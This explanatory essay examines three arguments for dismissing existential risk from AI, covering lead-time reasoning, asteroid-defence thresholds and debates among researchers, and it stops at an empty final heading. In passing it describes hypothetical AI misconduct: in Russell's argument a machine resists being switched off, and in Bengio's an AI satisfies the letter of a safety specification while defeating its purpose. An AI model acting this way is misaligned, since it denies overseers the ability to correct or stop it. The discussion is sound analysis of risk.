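# Three arguments for dismissing existential risk from AI, and the replies to them: "it's too soon to worry", "we're the experts", and tribalism

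## What are the three arguments, and what are they about?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Some computer scientists, philosophers and technology executives (here called "the concerned") think this risk is serious enough to act on now. Skeptics think it is negligible, unproven or not worth acting on yet. Since about 2014, skeptics have often relied on three arguments: that it is too soon to worry, that the people who build AI know better, and that the worry expresses a group's fears and loyalties. The concerned have replied to all three, and some have used the third against the skeptics.

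All three arguments give a reason to set the worry aside without first examining how an AI system would cause the harm. Whether it is reasonable to skip that step is a separate question from whether AI is dangerous, though people often confuse the two.

### The worry

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading textbook on AI, gives a compact version of the worry in *Human Compatible* (2019). Engineers usually build an AI system by giving it an objective and making it good at reaching that objective. They cannot write down everything people care about, so the objective leaves things out. With a weak system this does little damage, since its makers can notice the fault, switch the machine off and try again. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds human ability across nearly all the tasks that matter, would find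 ways of reaching the objective that its makers never considered, including ways that ruin whatever they left out. In one of Russell's examples, a machine given the task of reversing the acidification of the oceans finds a catalyst that works, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. People might also be unable to switch such a machine off. Almost any objective gives it a reason to stop them, since it cannot reach the objective once it is off. A machine could do all this without malice or consciousness if there is a mismatch between what it pursues and what its makers or users want, which researchers call misalignment, and it is capable enough for the mismatch to matter.

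At least two steps in this argument are open to doubt. Perhaps nobody will ever build such a machine, or perhaps engineers will stop giving machines fixed objectives before anyone does. Russell hopes for the second, and much of his book proposes machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore accept correction.

### The quarrel of 2014 to 2016

The idea is much older than the dispute about it. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines would design better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Neither remark started a large public argument.

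In 2014, while the film *Transcendence* was in cinemas, Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek warned in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes did serious research on the problem, and wrote that people would not be so complacent if an alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades. In the same year, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book that argued for taking the danger seriously without claiming that a breakthrough was near.

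Several famous people then voiced concern about AI. Elon Musk called it potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Hawking suggested late in 2014 that advanced AI could mean the end of the human race, and in January 2015 Bill Gates told Reddit users that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence", as TechRadar reported in *Scared of robots*. Gates was more measured than Hawking, since he expected machines to do many useful jobs first and placed the danger a few decades after that.

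Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, replied to Musk and Hawking in December 2014, in a piece excerpted in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He accused them of confusing intelligence with autonomy, and said that a calculator does not start making calculations of its own. He added that the field was at a very early stage and that its programs could not pass a fourth-grade science test. Michael Littman of Brown University called enslavement or destruction by superintelligent machines "purely science fiction". According to Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*, Littman also objected on technical grounds, testing the idea of runaway intelligence against the pace at which computer chips improve and against the NP-completeness of problems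 that human intelligence involves. No known method solves every large case of an NP-complete problem quickly.

Press coverage then became part of the dispute. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with existential risks, published an open letter about making AI benefit society, and some news outlets presented it as a call to protect humanity from machines. The magazine Popular Science accused those journalists of lying. Its article *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* conceded that some researchers were extremely concerned about superintelligence, but called them an extreme minority. By March the contrast between worried celebrities and calm scientists was a news story of its own, as in Sherman's *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (2015) in Fortune. That month Andrew Ng, a leading expert on machine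 learning, likened the worry about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In June the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, held a debate titled *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* (2015). It also gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about AI.

Etzioni returned to the subject in 2016, when he told Scientific American, for *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, that AI had a long way to go before people should worry about turning the world over to machines. He also polled AI researchers to show that the experts did not share Bostrom's fears. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to the poll in MIT Technology Review, mainly argued that Bostrom's book was influential because it explained the danger, and that a survey of opinion does not address that explanation.

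All three arguments returned in 2026, but by then heads and employees of AI companies were voicing the worry themselves. Many chief executives acknowledge the danger and talk about coming to terms with it, according to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Russell was still making his case that August in Air Mail's *The View from Here*, which describes him as having called AI both an opportunity and a threat since the 1990s.

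### Russell's classification

Russell devotes the sixth chapter of *Human Compatible*, "The Not-So-Great AI Debate", to the objections he had met in print and at conferences. He sorts them into three kinds.

- **Denial:** the problem is not real.
- **Deflection:** the problem is real, but nobody should try to solve it, because it has no solution, because other things matter more, or because talking about it does harm.
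- **Quick fixes:** the problem is real and has an easy answer, such as switching the machine off, sealing it in a box or merging with it.

"Too soon" and "we're the experts" appear under the heading of denial, along with cruder remarks, such as the point that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Tribalism, the habit of judging claims by which camp they help instead of by the evidence, has its own heading because Russell uses it to explain why the debate goes so badly.

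Russell classes "too soon to worry" as denial, but by his own definitions it looks closer to deflection, since a person can say it without denying that there will be something to worry about later. The difference affects the reply. Explaining why the danger is possible at all addresses someone who denies the problem, but someone who wants to wait needs to hear what harm waiting could do. "Denial" is also a loaded word, and few skeptics would accept Russell's label for themselves (elsewhere in the book he writes of "denialism" among AI researchers).

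### The arguments as premises and conclusions

Skeptics have mostly put these arguments in interviews and short articles, where half the premises go unstated. What follows is a reconstruction in terms that a skeptic could accept. The argument from timing runs:

1. AI systems able to threaten humanity are decades away, if they ever come.
2. Nobody knows what those systems will look like, so work on their dangers would achieve little now, and there will be time to do it when the systems are closer.
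3. Worry has costs today, because it draws attention and money from present problems and may turn people against a useful technology.
4. Therefore people should not worry about the danger, or spend much on it, yet.

Etzioni's fourth-grade science tests support premise 1 but have no bearing on premise 2, and the conclusion needs both. A distant danger can still call for early work if the work takes long enough, and most of Russell's reply argues this point. Premise 3 had its own defenders. Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (2015) raises the concern that alarming claims confuse the public and may drive away investors and students.

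The argument from expertise is this:

1. To judge whether a technology could escape control, a person needs to know how it works.
2. AI researchers have that knowledge, and the famous people who raise the alarm mostly do not.
3. AI researchers do not regard superintelligence as a serious threat.
4. Therefore the public should believe the researchers and discount the alarm.

Erik Sofge nearly stated the whole argument in Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). He chose his interviewees for their work in machine learning, reported that they gave superintelligence a low priority as a research topic, and asked why Gates's unsupported comments should outweigh their view. Russell calls this reasoning ad hominem, an argument that attacks the speaker instead of what is said. That label fits only part of the argument. Discounting Hawking because he was a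 physicist is arguing about the speaker, but giving weight to people who know a subject is not fallacious, and everyone does it with doctors and structural engineers. People worried about AI do it too. Scott Alexander, in his Slate Star Codex *Book Review* of *Human Compatible*, valued the book partly as proof that top scientists now took AI safety seriously. So whether the argument succeeds depends on its premises. Premise 3 is a factual claim that surveys can check. Premise 1 is harder to settle, because knowing how to build a thing and knowing what it will do in the world may be different kinds of knowledge.

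The argument from tribalism is easiest to see with a gap in it:

1. The members of a certain group say that AI [does / does not] threaten humanity mainly because of what they fear, or because of what the claim does for their group, and only secondarily because of the evidence.
2. When people hold an opinion for such reasons, the fact that they hold it is no evidence that it is true.
3. Therefore others may disregard what the group says about AI.

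In 2014 and 2015, skeptics accused people worried about AI of fear, hysteria and Luddism more often than of tribalism, but the charge was of the same type. Etzioni traced the worry to a fear of becoming irrelevant. Sofge wrote of "robo-phobics" and their "anti-artificial-intelligence dream team". The machine-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who then dismissed the risk, went further in Popular Science, saying he feared that "crazy people" who believed in extreme danger might target researchers like him.

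Russell argues that tribalism leads some AI researchers to deny that AI poses an existential risk. When a panel of AI researchers wrote in the 2016 AI100 report that superhuman robots were probably not even possible, he suspected them of defending their field against what they took to be an attack. He treats tribalism as the main motive in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, but in his book he lists it second, after the natural wish to be rid of an uncomfortable problem. He also sees tribalism among opponents of a technology, who, he writes, become convinced that its risks are insuperable and treat a member who discusses remedies as a traitor.

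Whichever side makes it, the argument supports less than that side tends to want. Premise 2 implies that the group's word carries no weight, but not that what the group says is false. Treating a belief's origin or motive as proof that it is false is the genetic fallacy. If both sides are right about each other, neither side's confidence is worth much as testimony, and people have to look at the reasons for each view.

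### What a refutation would show

Even if all three arguments fail, it does not follow that AI threatens humanity, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. The remark about calculators, for example, is a bad argument. Russell is right that skill at arithmetic would not equip anything to take over the world, but that leaves open whether superhuman AI is dangerous. Likewise, refuting a bad argument for concern about AI does not show that the concern is unfounded.

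Russell ends his survey by complaining that skeptics have failed to explain why superintelligent systems will necessarily remain under human control. That is a rather demanding standard, since people can judge the risk to be small or large without being certain whether control will hold. He makes a better point earlier in the book, about the idea that some level of machine intelligence is beyond human ingenuity. He writes that conceding this is logically possible is very different from being willing to bet the future of the human race on it.

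How much people worried about AI must prove also depends on what they claim. Slate Star Codex observes that Russell defends a much weaker claim than Bostrom does. Russell's claim is roughly that if technology keeps advancing, AI will eventually become smarter than people, and that maybe this is worth worrying about. Objections to such a modest claim are easier to answer, but answering them does little to support the view that extinction is likely.

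Some objections to existential risk from AI fall outside the three arguments because they don't concern timing, credentials or motives. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, for example, denies that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals that humans had set, yet fail to understand the problems it was causing them. Russell answers that the program might understand the problems and have no reason to care.

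## When is it too soon to prepare for a danger with no known date?

The best-known version of the argument from timing is Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars, which people usually quote without the reason he gave. Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the comparison in an interview that is still available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, and that Robohub had shared under the same title by 27 February 2015. He said that in a few hundred years people might be dying of pollution on a crowded Mars, and that this would be a pressing issue, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". AI that turned evil might be hundreds or thousands of years away, he said, and he did not know how to work productively on a problem that distant.

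Ng also gave evidence that human-level AI was far off. By then, translation programs had processed far more paired English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. When the interviewer asked about the next 40 years, Ng gave no date.

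In March 2016 he repeated the comparison at a conference and admitted that robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about, as Higginbotham reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016). A year later Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne (2017), in *AI's Promise and Risks*, quoted him as adding that "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out". In 2015 he had given a different reason, that early work was "not productive". A person could believe either claim without the other, because whether early work can achieve anything depends on the record of such work, while whether there is plenty of time depends on how long preparation takes and how many years remain.

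### Imminence and the trip to Mars

In *Human Compatible*, Russell first replies that skeptics who object that dangerous AI is far off are attacking a straw man, because the case for concern never assumed it was near. He quotes Bostrom's disclaimer that an imminent breakthrough was "no part of the argument" of *Superintelligence*. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of skeptical arguments, makes the same point.

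This is right about Bostrom, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks a program's failure at a fourth-grade science test shows there is nothing to worry about. It is a weaker answer to Ng, who did not accuse anyone of predicting an early arrival. It also doesn't defend people who demand urgent action because they expect superintelligence within a few years. Evidence that it is further off is a fair objection to that urgency.

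Russell also objects to comparing AI risk with overpopulation on Mars. He argues that overpopulation there sounds absurd partly because hardly anyone expects people to try moving billions of humans to Mars, whereas huge scientific and technical resources already go into making machines more capable. He therefore proposes a different comparison, in which humanity plans to move to Mars without considering what it will breathe, drink or eat on arrival.

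Russell's version corrects a real fault in Ng's comparison and deals with what makes it funny, but it does not answer Ng's reason for making it. Heavy spending shows only that people are trying to reach a goal, which may still be far off. And anyone planning a Mars settlement knows that the settlers will need air, whereas Ng complained that he could not tell what the equivalent of air would be for a machine that nobody knew how to build.

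### Lead time

Russell's most important reply is that the right time to start worrying about a serious problem depends on when the problem will occur and on how long it will take to prepare and put in place a solution (the lead time).

Let T be the time at which dangerous AI arrives, s the time at which work on a protection begins, and L the lead time, all in years and counting from today. The protection is ready at s + L, so the work is late if

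T < s + L.

If people knew when the danger would arrive (T) and how long preparation would take (L), they could wait until T − L to start and lose nothing. They know neither, so the useful question is how likely they are to be late if they start at time s, which is P(T < s + L). Starting later can raise that probability but never lower it, as long as L stays the same.

Suppose a protection takes 15 years to prepare, and someone thinks dangerous AI has a 25% chance of arriving within 15 years and a 50% chance of arriving within 25 (the numbers are invented). If work starts today, there is a 25% chance that the protection will be late. If work starts in ten years, it will finish in year 25, and the chance of being late rises to 50%. The delay doubles the risk, even though this person sees a 50% chance that dangerous AI is more than 25 years away.

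The answer is sensitive to L. If the protection took only five years, starting ten years from now would leave a 25% chance of finishing too late, the same as starting the 15-year job today. If it took 25 years, even starting today would leave a 50% chance.

Ng's argument requires near-certainty that dangerous AI won't arrive in the next few decades. If he were sure it was centuries away, the chance of being late would be close to zero on either starting date, and he could reasonably wait. But a best guess of several centuries does not provide that certainty. Someone can think that AI will most likely take 200 years and still give it a 10% chance of arriving within 25. If that person waits ten years to begin the 15-year job, they have a 10% chance of being late.

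Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy take this reasoning too far. They argue that any chance of early superintelligence, however small, favours preparing immediately, and they liken delay to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already burning. But almost every imaginable disaster has some chance of happening soon, and nobody can prepare for all of them. Extinguishers are worth buying because house fires are fairly common and extinguishers are cheap.

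In *Human Compatible*, Russell returns to the alien civilisation of his 2014 article. As TIME retells it, the aliens give 30 to 50 years' notice and humanity sends an out-of-office reply. This is foolish because nobody knows how long a defence would take to build. If it were known to take 15 years, humanity could spend the next 15 years on other things and still be ready for the earliest possible landing. Russell argues for acting early against an asteroid for much the same reason, that people cannot say in advance how much time they will need. An unknown lead time is a good reason to begin at least the part of the work that would show how long the rest will take.

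### Where a skeptic can still resist

A higher chance of being late does not settle whether to start now, because starting has a cost. Compare starting today with starting in ten years. The earlier start is worthwhile if

D × h × e × V > C.

D is the reduction in the chance of being late (0.25 in the example), and h is the chance that dangerous AI causes a catastrophe if it arrives before the protection. The share of that danger that the finished protection would remove is e. V is the value of avoiding the catastrophe, and C is the value of what people give up by starting ten years sooner.

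Suppose, again for illustration, that one person puts h and e at 10% each. By those estimates, starting earlier would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.25 percentage points, or 1 in 400. A skeptic who puts h at 0.1% and e at 1% gets a reduction of 1 in 400,000. The two could agree about when AI will arrive and how long protection takes, and still disagree about whether to begin.

So a skeptic can dispute h, e or C. Ng told his interviewer that he saw no way for the software he worked on to turn evil, which is an objection to h because it concerns the danger and not its date. His remark about unproductive work amounts to a low e. He also thought that machines displacing workers was the bigger worry, and C rises if the two problems must share the same money and attention.

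People worried about AI could answer that V is enormous, since it includes the lives of everyone on Earth and perhaps of everyone who might come after. But unless they also defend their values for h and e, that answer would justify almost any expense against almost any imagined danger. It also doesn't help when the money could instead protect against another cause of extinction, because V then appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

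The cost of preparing, C, depends on what people worried about AI are asking for. Paying a few dozen researchers costs little, but Russell wants engineers to replace the fixed-objective model of AI and rebuild the foundations of the field. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the asteroid passage in Russell's *Human Compatible* and objects that Russell has not made "a remotely sufficient case for such a huge ask", when people are so far from knowing even roughly what is coming. This is a serious objection to rebuilding a field, but a much weaker one to paying a few dozen researchers.

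The comparison is crude in ways that could favour either side. It assumes that late work is worthless, although a half-finished protection might still prevent some harm. It also assumes that work done today is as good as work done in ten years, but by then researchers may know more about the systems they are protecting people from and so need less time.

### How space agencies decide when to start

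Russell imagines a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. He writes that nobody would wait until 2068 to start preparing, and that there would be a worldwide emergency project. Space agencies have rules for this situation, so we can check his guess against what they do.

Two groups that the United Nations endorses share the job. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links the observatories and institutions that find and track asteroids. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together the space agencies that would have to send a mission to one. IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017) gives the thresholds on which they agreed:

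| Action | Chance of impact | Size | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | above 1% | above 10 metres | no limit |
| Preparation on the ground begins | above 10% | above 20 metres | within 20 years |
| SMPAG begins planning possible missions | above 1% | above 50 metres | within 50 years |

The criteria still appear as "completed and applied" in SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025).

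The thresholds are based partly on lead time. Mission planning has a 50-year window because several decades of warning leave time to send a spacecraft to study the object. IAWN and SMPAG describe the 1% threshold as a compromise between "not being overly alarmist and not warning too late for necessary action", so they do not treat every non-zero chance as a reason to act.

When Russell published his example in 2019, 2069 was exactly 50 years away. A large asteroid certain to hit then would have been just inside the window for mission planning, so he was right that work would begin decades ahead. But his emergency project goes beyond the rules, which call for planning possible missions at that range and leave preparation on the ground until the last 20 years. The date alone wouldn't trigger any action. In slides from 2016, SMPAG used the example of 2000 SG344, a real asteroid with possible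 impacts from 2069 onwards. Its combined chance of impact was 0.22%, too low for a warning, and at about 37 metres it was too small for mission planning.

The system had its first real test in January 2025. A telescope in Chile had detected the asteroid 2024 YR4 the month before. On 29 January, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) estimated that the asteroid was 40 to 90 metres across, had a 1.3% chance of hitting Earth, and could cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres from the impact. At a meeting the following week, IAWN (2025) recorded that this was the first formal notification it had had to issue.

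SMPAG considered the case on 31 January and concluded that it was too early for immediate action. On 5 February, when the impact probability was 1.6%, SMPAG began discussing activities but judged it premature to recommend specific missions. The probability peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. Five days later it was 0.004%, and IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave the all-clear on 24 February, less than four weeks after the warning. Webb telescope observations later narrowed the size estimate to between 53 and 67 metres, according to NASA, which put the object just over the size threshold for mission planning.

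A skeptic could cite this episode in support of waiting. Professional planners faced a danger with a date, an approximate size and a probability above their own threshold, and they said it was too soon to act. They were right to wait, because they knew when better information would come. Astronomers could observe the asteroid until early April 2025, and then not again until June 2028. SMPAG planned to decide again by around early April 2025 at the latest. A three-month delay used up little of the nearly eight years available. If the group had put off all mission work until 2028, it would have had about four and a half years left, too little for any mission with a longer lead time.

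The rising probability was not much of a reason to hurry. The European Space Agency explained at the time that an asteroid's chance of impact often rises at first and then drops quickly to zero. Each new observation shrinks the region through which the asteroid might pass, so Earth takes up a growing share of that region until further observations usually place Earth outside it. For instance, astronomers had ruled out a 2029 impact by the asteroid Apophis by 2006, and a 2036 impact by 2013, according to an SMPAG report on the thresholds. Ruling out an impact does not show that the warning was mistaken, since a 1.3% chance of impact is also a nearly 99% chance of a miss.

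But the space agencies had been meeting weekly since August 2024, months before anyone had seen 2024 YR4, to plan a response to an invented asteroid. SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) describes teams working on reconnaissance, deflection, spacecraft design, costs and communication. SMPAG considered it premature to recommend missions against one particular asteroid, but not to work out in advance how such missions would go. A skeptic who cites its patience about 2024 YR4 should also take account of this planning.

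### What astronomers can measure

The thresholds work because an orbit can be measured. Three centres calculated the impact probability for 2024 YR4 from observations pooled by astronomers around the world, and IAWN began preparing its notification once all three agreed that it had passed 1%. Nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe in this way. A person's p(doom), the probability they give to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe from AI, is a judgement, and people with similar knowledge give very different figures. A 1% threshold for AI would have no agreed number to apply to, so people would disagree about whether the world crossed it years ago or never will.

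AI also has nothing like the observing schedule that made SMPAG's wait reasonable. Someone who proposes waiting until the danger is clearer needs to say what would make it clearer, and why that evidence should arrive at least L years before the AI does. There may be a good answer, for example if AI systems fail in small ways long before they can fail in large ones. Without one, people who wait may learn about the danger too late to prepare.

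Russell's example also assumes what many skeptics dispute. His asteroid is on a collision course, so the chance of harm is close to 100%. That assumption is fair for showing that distance in time is not enough reason to wait, but it means the example is not evidence that AI is dangerous.

Unlike an asteroid, AI arrives because people build it, so T is partly a matter of choice. Developers could slow down to allow more time for work on protection. That would also delay whatever benefits the technology brings, and a skeptic would be right to count that loss as part of C.

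## Can useful safety work be done before the dangerous systems exist?

A skeptic can accept that dangerous AI might arrive before any protection is ready and still see no point in starting now, because safeguards designed before anyone knows what the dangerous systems will look like are guesses and might be useless. A wrong guess wastes effort and may also do harm. This version of "too soon" is harder to answer than one that depends on a long timeline, because the skeptic doesn't have to deny the danger or predict when it will arrive.

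### Airbags and turbojets

Michael Littman, an AI risk skeptic, told an interviewer in 2015 that proposing specific mechanisms against the threat was like trying to "engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". His full answer, which Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote in a footnote, is milder than this comparison suggests. He saw nothing wrong with raising awareness or scoping out possibilities, but he called it futile to seriously study how to make human-level AI safe before anyone understood it.

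According to Kaufman (2017), *Conversation with Michael Littman*, Littman thought people would probably build machines as smart as humans eventually, but considered them very far off, both in years and in the technical and conceptual work still to do. The airbag argument depends more on the missing ideas than on the number of years. New ideas can come slowly or quickly, so a person can accept the argument without having a view on when the machines will arrive.

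Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that the AI safety community has published a good deal of research. This is a weak reply, because people could also publish a good deal about airbags for vehicles that are never built. Their better reply is that AI systems already act in the world, so researchers can study how to build them and how to make them safe at the same time. Littman's airbag analogy leaves out that in 2015 there were already plenty of machines that learned, though none had human-level intelligence. Similarly, before there were cars, railways had shown what happens to passengers when a fast vehicle stops suddenly. From that, people could have understood roughly what an airbag was for, though not how to design one.

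Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, compared AI with jet aircraft. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, quotes him as saying that worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI today is like worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. NDTV's *Meta Scientist Yann LeCun Dismisses AI Threat To Humanity*, which relays a BBC interview, gives the year as 1930. In a fuller version, from TIME's 2023 interview *Yann LeCun*, he imagined engineers in 1960 building the first transatlantic jet, putting a thousand people in it without testing it and hoping it would not blow up. He said that would have been stupid, and that nobody will build superintelligence that way either. Airliners became safe through decades of fine tuning, and he expects the same of AI.

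TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's answer, saying that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error that made aviation safe. Those deaths don't refute him, because aviation did become safe. Engineers could learn from each crash because it killed only the people on board, and others were left to investigate. His comparison fails only if the first serious failure of a superintelligence leaves nobody able to correct it. LeCun denies that a slightly flawed system would immediately take over and escape control. He may be right, but his comparison assumes that AI failures will be survivable, and the history of jets isn't evidence for that.

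LeCun also told TIME that he had thought for years about how to make such systems safe. He proposed hard-wiring objectives into a machine so that it cannot produce an output that breaks its guardrails. He said designing the guardrails would not be so difficult because it is "somewhat similar to designing laws for people". This is early safety work, since he said in the same interview that nobody had yet designed the kind of system it is meant for.

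In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, who by 2024 had come to take the danger seriously, describes how a safety specification could fail. Suppose an AI must pursue a goal G within a safety specification S. If an easy way to reach G respects every reading of S, there is no problem. Otherwise, the AI has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it is likely to find a reading of S that keeps to the letter but defeats the purpose. Corporate lawyers do this with statutes. Legislators then patch the statutes, but they may not get many attempts against something cleverer than the lawyers. Because Bengio has described the mechanism, other people can look for faults in it now.

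Bengio is addressing people who trust companies and existing law to keep AI safe, and he has in mind a specification written in ordinary language. LeCun could answer that his guardrails would be built into the machine, but somebody would still have to define what counts as breaking them. Bengio and LeCun can debate this before the machine exists, and the debate will help whoever eventually builds it.

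### Preparing for shocks

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more developed case against early measures in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society over decades, about as much as electricity or the internet did. They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They think it is pointless for now to look beyond the level of progress they describe, though they do not claim that progress will stop there. They compare this to the dawn of the Industrial Revolution, when people would have done well to think about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

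Narayanan and Kapoor think that preparing for superintelligence could make the world more dangerous as well as waste effort. Governments that feared an uncontrollable machine would try to keep powerful AI in few hands, through export controls, licences or a ban on releasing models for anyone to download and run, an approach they call nonproliferation. It would concentrate the market, and if many applications relied on the same model, a flaw in that model would expose all of them, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. It would also leave only a few companies with the access that safety researchers need. If the real danger is people using AI for terrorism, cyberwarfare or exploitation, these measures would weaken the defence against it.

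They recommend resilience instead, by which they mean acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. Their proposals include funding for research on AI risks, early warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They expect these measures to help whatever AI turns out to be. They would also cautiously promote competition and open releases, though they admit that this might make a superintelligence harder to control.

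Narayanan and Kapoor want people to prepare early and object only to some kinds of preparation. Their term "speculative risk" can make this easy to miss. They call a risk speculative when nobody knows whether its true size is zero and further research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid 2024 YR4, and they put catastrophic misalignment in the same class. Astronomers ruled out an impact by observing the asteroid with telescopes, which they had to do early. If a risk is speculative in this sense, that is a good reason to start studying it but a poor reason to restrict everyone's freedom.

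The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to improve itself rapidly within years, reads them less charitably. In its 2025 reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group takes them to be telling governments to give speculative risks low priority. It compares this with reactions to COVID-19 in March 2020, when some people extrapolated from the spread of the virus in Wuhan and others held that predicting a global pandemic required too many unproven assumptions. The group anticipates the complaint that it has picked a scare that came true and passed over others that didn't, such as the 1910 panic about Halley's Comet. It answers that it only wants people to stop acting as if great uncertainty meant safety.

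That is fair, but the example settles less than it seems to. By March 2020 the virus existed and doctors could count its victims. Nobody had to guess what kind of thing it would be, whereas Littman's argument rests on our having to guess this about dangerous AI systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't say when the world they describe might give way to something else. The AI Futures Project guesses from their comparison with electricity that they might mean 50 to 100 years, and argues that some preparation would be worthwhile even then. It lists four problems that people now wish earlier generations had tackled: climate change, the American federal debt, antibiotic-resistant bacteria, and unaffordable housing. These are good examples of the harm delay does when the remedy is known. Governments could have built more reactors and houses, and doctors could have prescribed fewer antibiotics. A skeptic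 could accept all four examples and still say that nobody knows the remedy for misaligned AI. The group comes closer to this dispute when it concedes that more distant risks are harder to foresee and prevent.

The two sides also agree on a lot. The AI Futures Project calls its opponents "maybe 75% allies" and shares their support for transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They mostly disagree about what to do when a measure against superintelligence would make some other danger worse, and each side's answer depends on how likely it thinks superintelligence is.

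### An hour now or an hour later

Whether work gains or loses value when done early depends on the kind of work. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord sorts these kinds and identifies one consideration in favour of waiting and four in favour of starting early.

Ord calls the reason for waiting nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Someone might spend ten years on making self-improving AI safer and then learn that another risk was larger, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation was the better approach. The usefulness of those ten years would depend on luck, though choosing to do the work would not be foolish. Littman's argument applies the same reasoning to a single problem.

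Work that corrects a movement's direction is more valuable when done early, because the movement loses more the longer it heads the wrong way. The same is true of work that makes people or organisations permanently more capable, just as a degree is more useful at the start of a career than at the end. Growth is another reason to start early. Money invested now might pay for twice as much labour in two or three decades, and an hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work, though Ord warns that a movement that grows too fast can lose its values or collapse. Starting early also helps when work has serial depth, meaning that its stages have to follow one another. Builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. Ord is least certain about this last reason, since the business examples he knew of had delays of a couple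 of years at most.

He concludes that people worried about existential risk should spend the next decade mainly on setting a direction, building capacity and growing, and leave most research on specific risks for later. He thinks it quite plausible that research on specific risks has less than a tenth of the expected value now that it would have later, and that work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much if done early. He makes exceptions for early technical research that can show whether a risk is credible, win academic respect for the subject, or keep a movement from becoming too abstract to survive.

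This is a large concession to the skeptics from someone who took the danger seriously. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, leans the other way and argues that, all else being equal, people should prefer earlier work, because nobody knows when they will have to face each risk. The two positions fit together. Suppose an hour of research today is worth k times as much as an hour at some later date that comes in time to be useful, and let p be the chance that the danger arrives before that date. The later hour will be wasted with probability p, so the hour today is the better choice if

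k > 1 − p.

Ord's guess about specific research puts k below 0.1, so it is better to wait unless the danger is more than 90% likely to arrive first. For someone who thinks early research keeps four-fifths of its value, a chance of just over 20% is enough to justify starting. Cotton-Barratt's point is about p and holds k fixed, as part of "all else being equal". Much of the disagreement about early research is therefore about how quickly it goes out of date. The inequality compares one hour with another and ignores serial depth. It also treats every early hour alike, although the first few researchers in an empty field can choose the most promising problems and so probably have a higher k than the thousandth.

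Ord's advice was also time-limited. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among a subgroup of leading researchers, so he reckoned most of the risk lay 25 to 35 years ahead. He wanted people to spend the decade ending in 2024 mainly on groundwork, so those who cite his essay today as a reason to put off technical research are applying his advice after the period it covered.

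Bengio adds the work of setting up laws, regulatory bodies and treaties, which he says takes years or even decades. This work may also go out of date more slowly, because a regulator is less tied to one design than an airbag is. The United States began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft in 1926, before anyone had flown a jet, and jets later came under the same sort of supervision. Bengio cites American aviation law as a model because it states principles and lets the regulator adapt to risks that the legislators did not foresee.

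Some institutional plans are less flexible. Bengio also discusses advanced chips that would run only code approved by a jointly chosen authority. Governments could use them to check that other countries were keeping to a treaty, and the plan looks feasible because few companies make such chips. As he points out, it could fail if someone discovered how to train powerful AI with far less computing power. The treaty would therefore depend on a correct prediction of what the dangerous systems will need.

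### Research that carried over and research that did not

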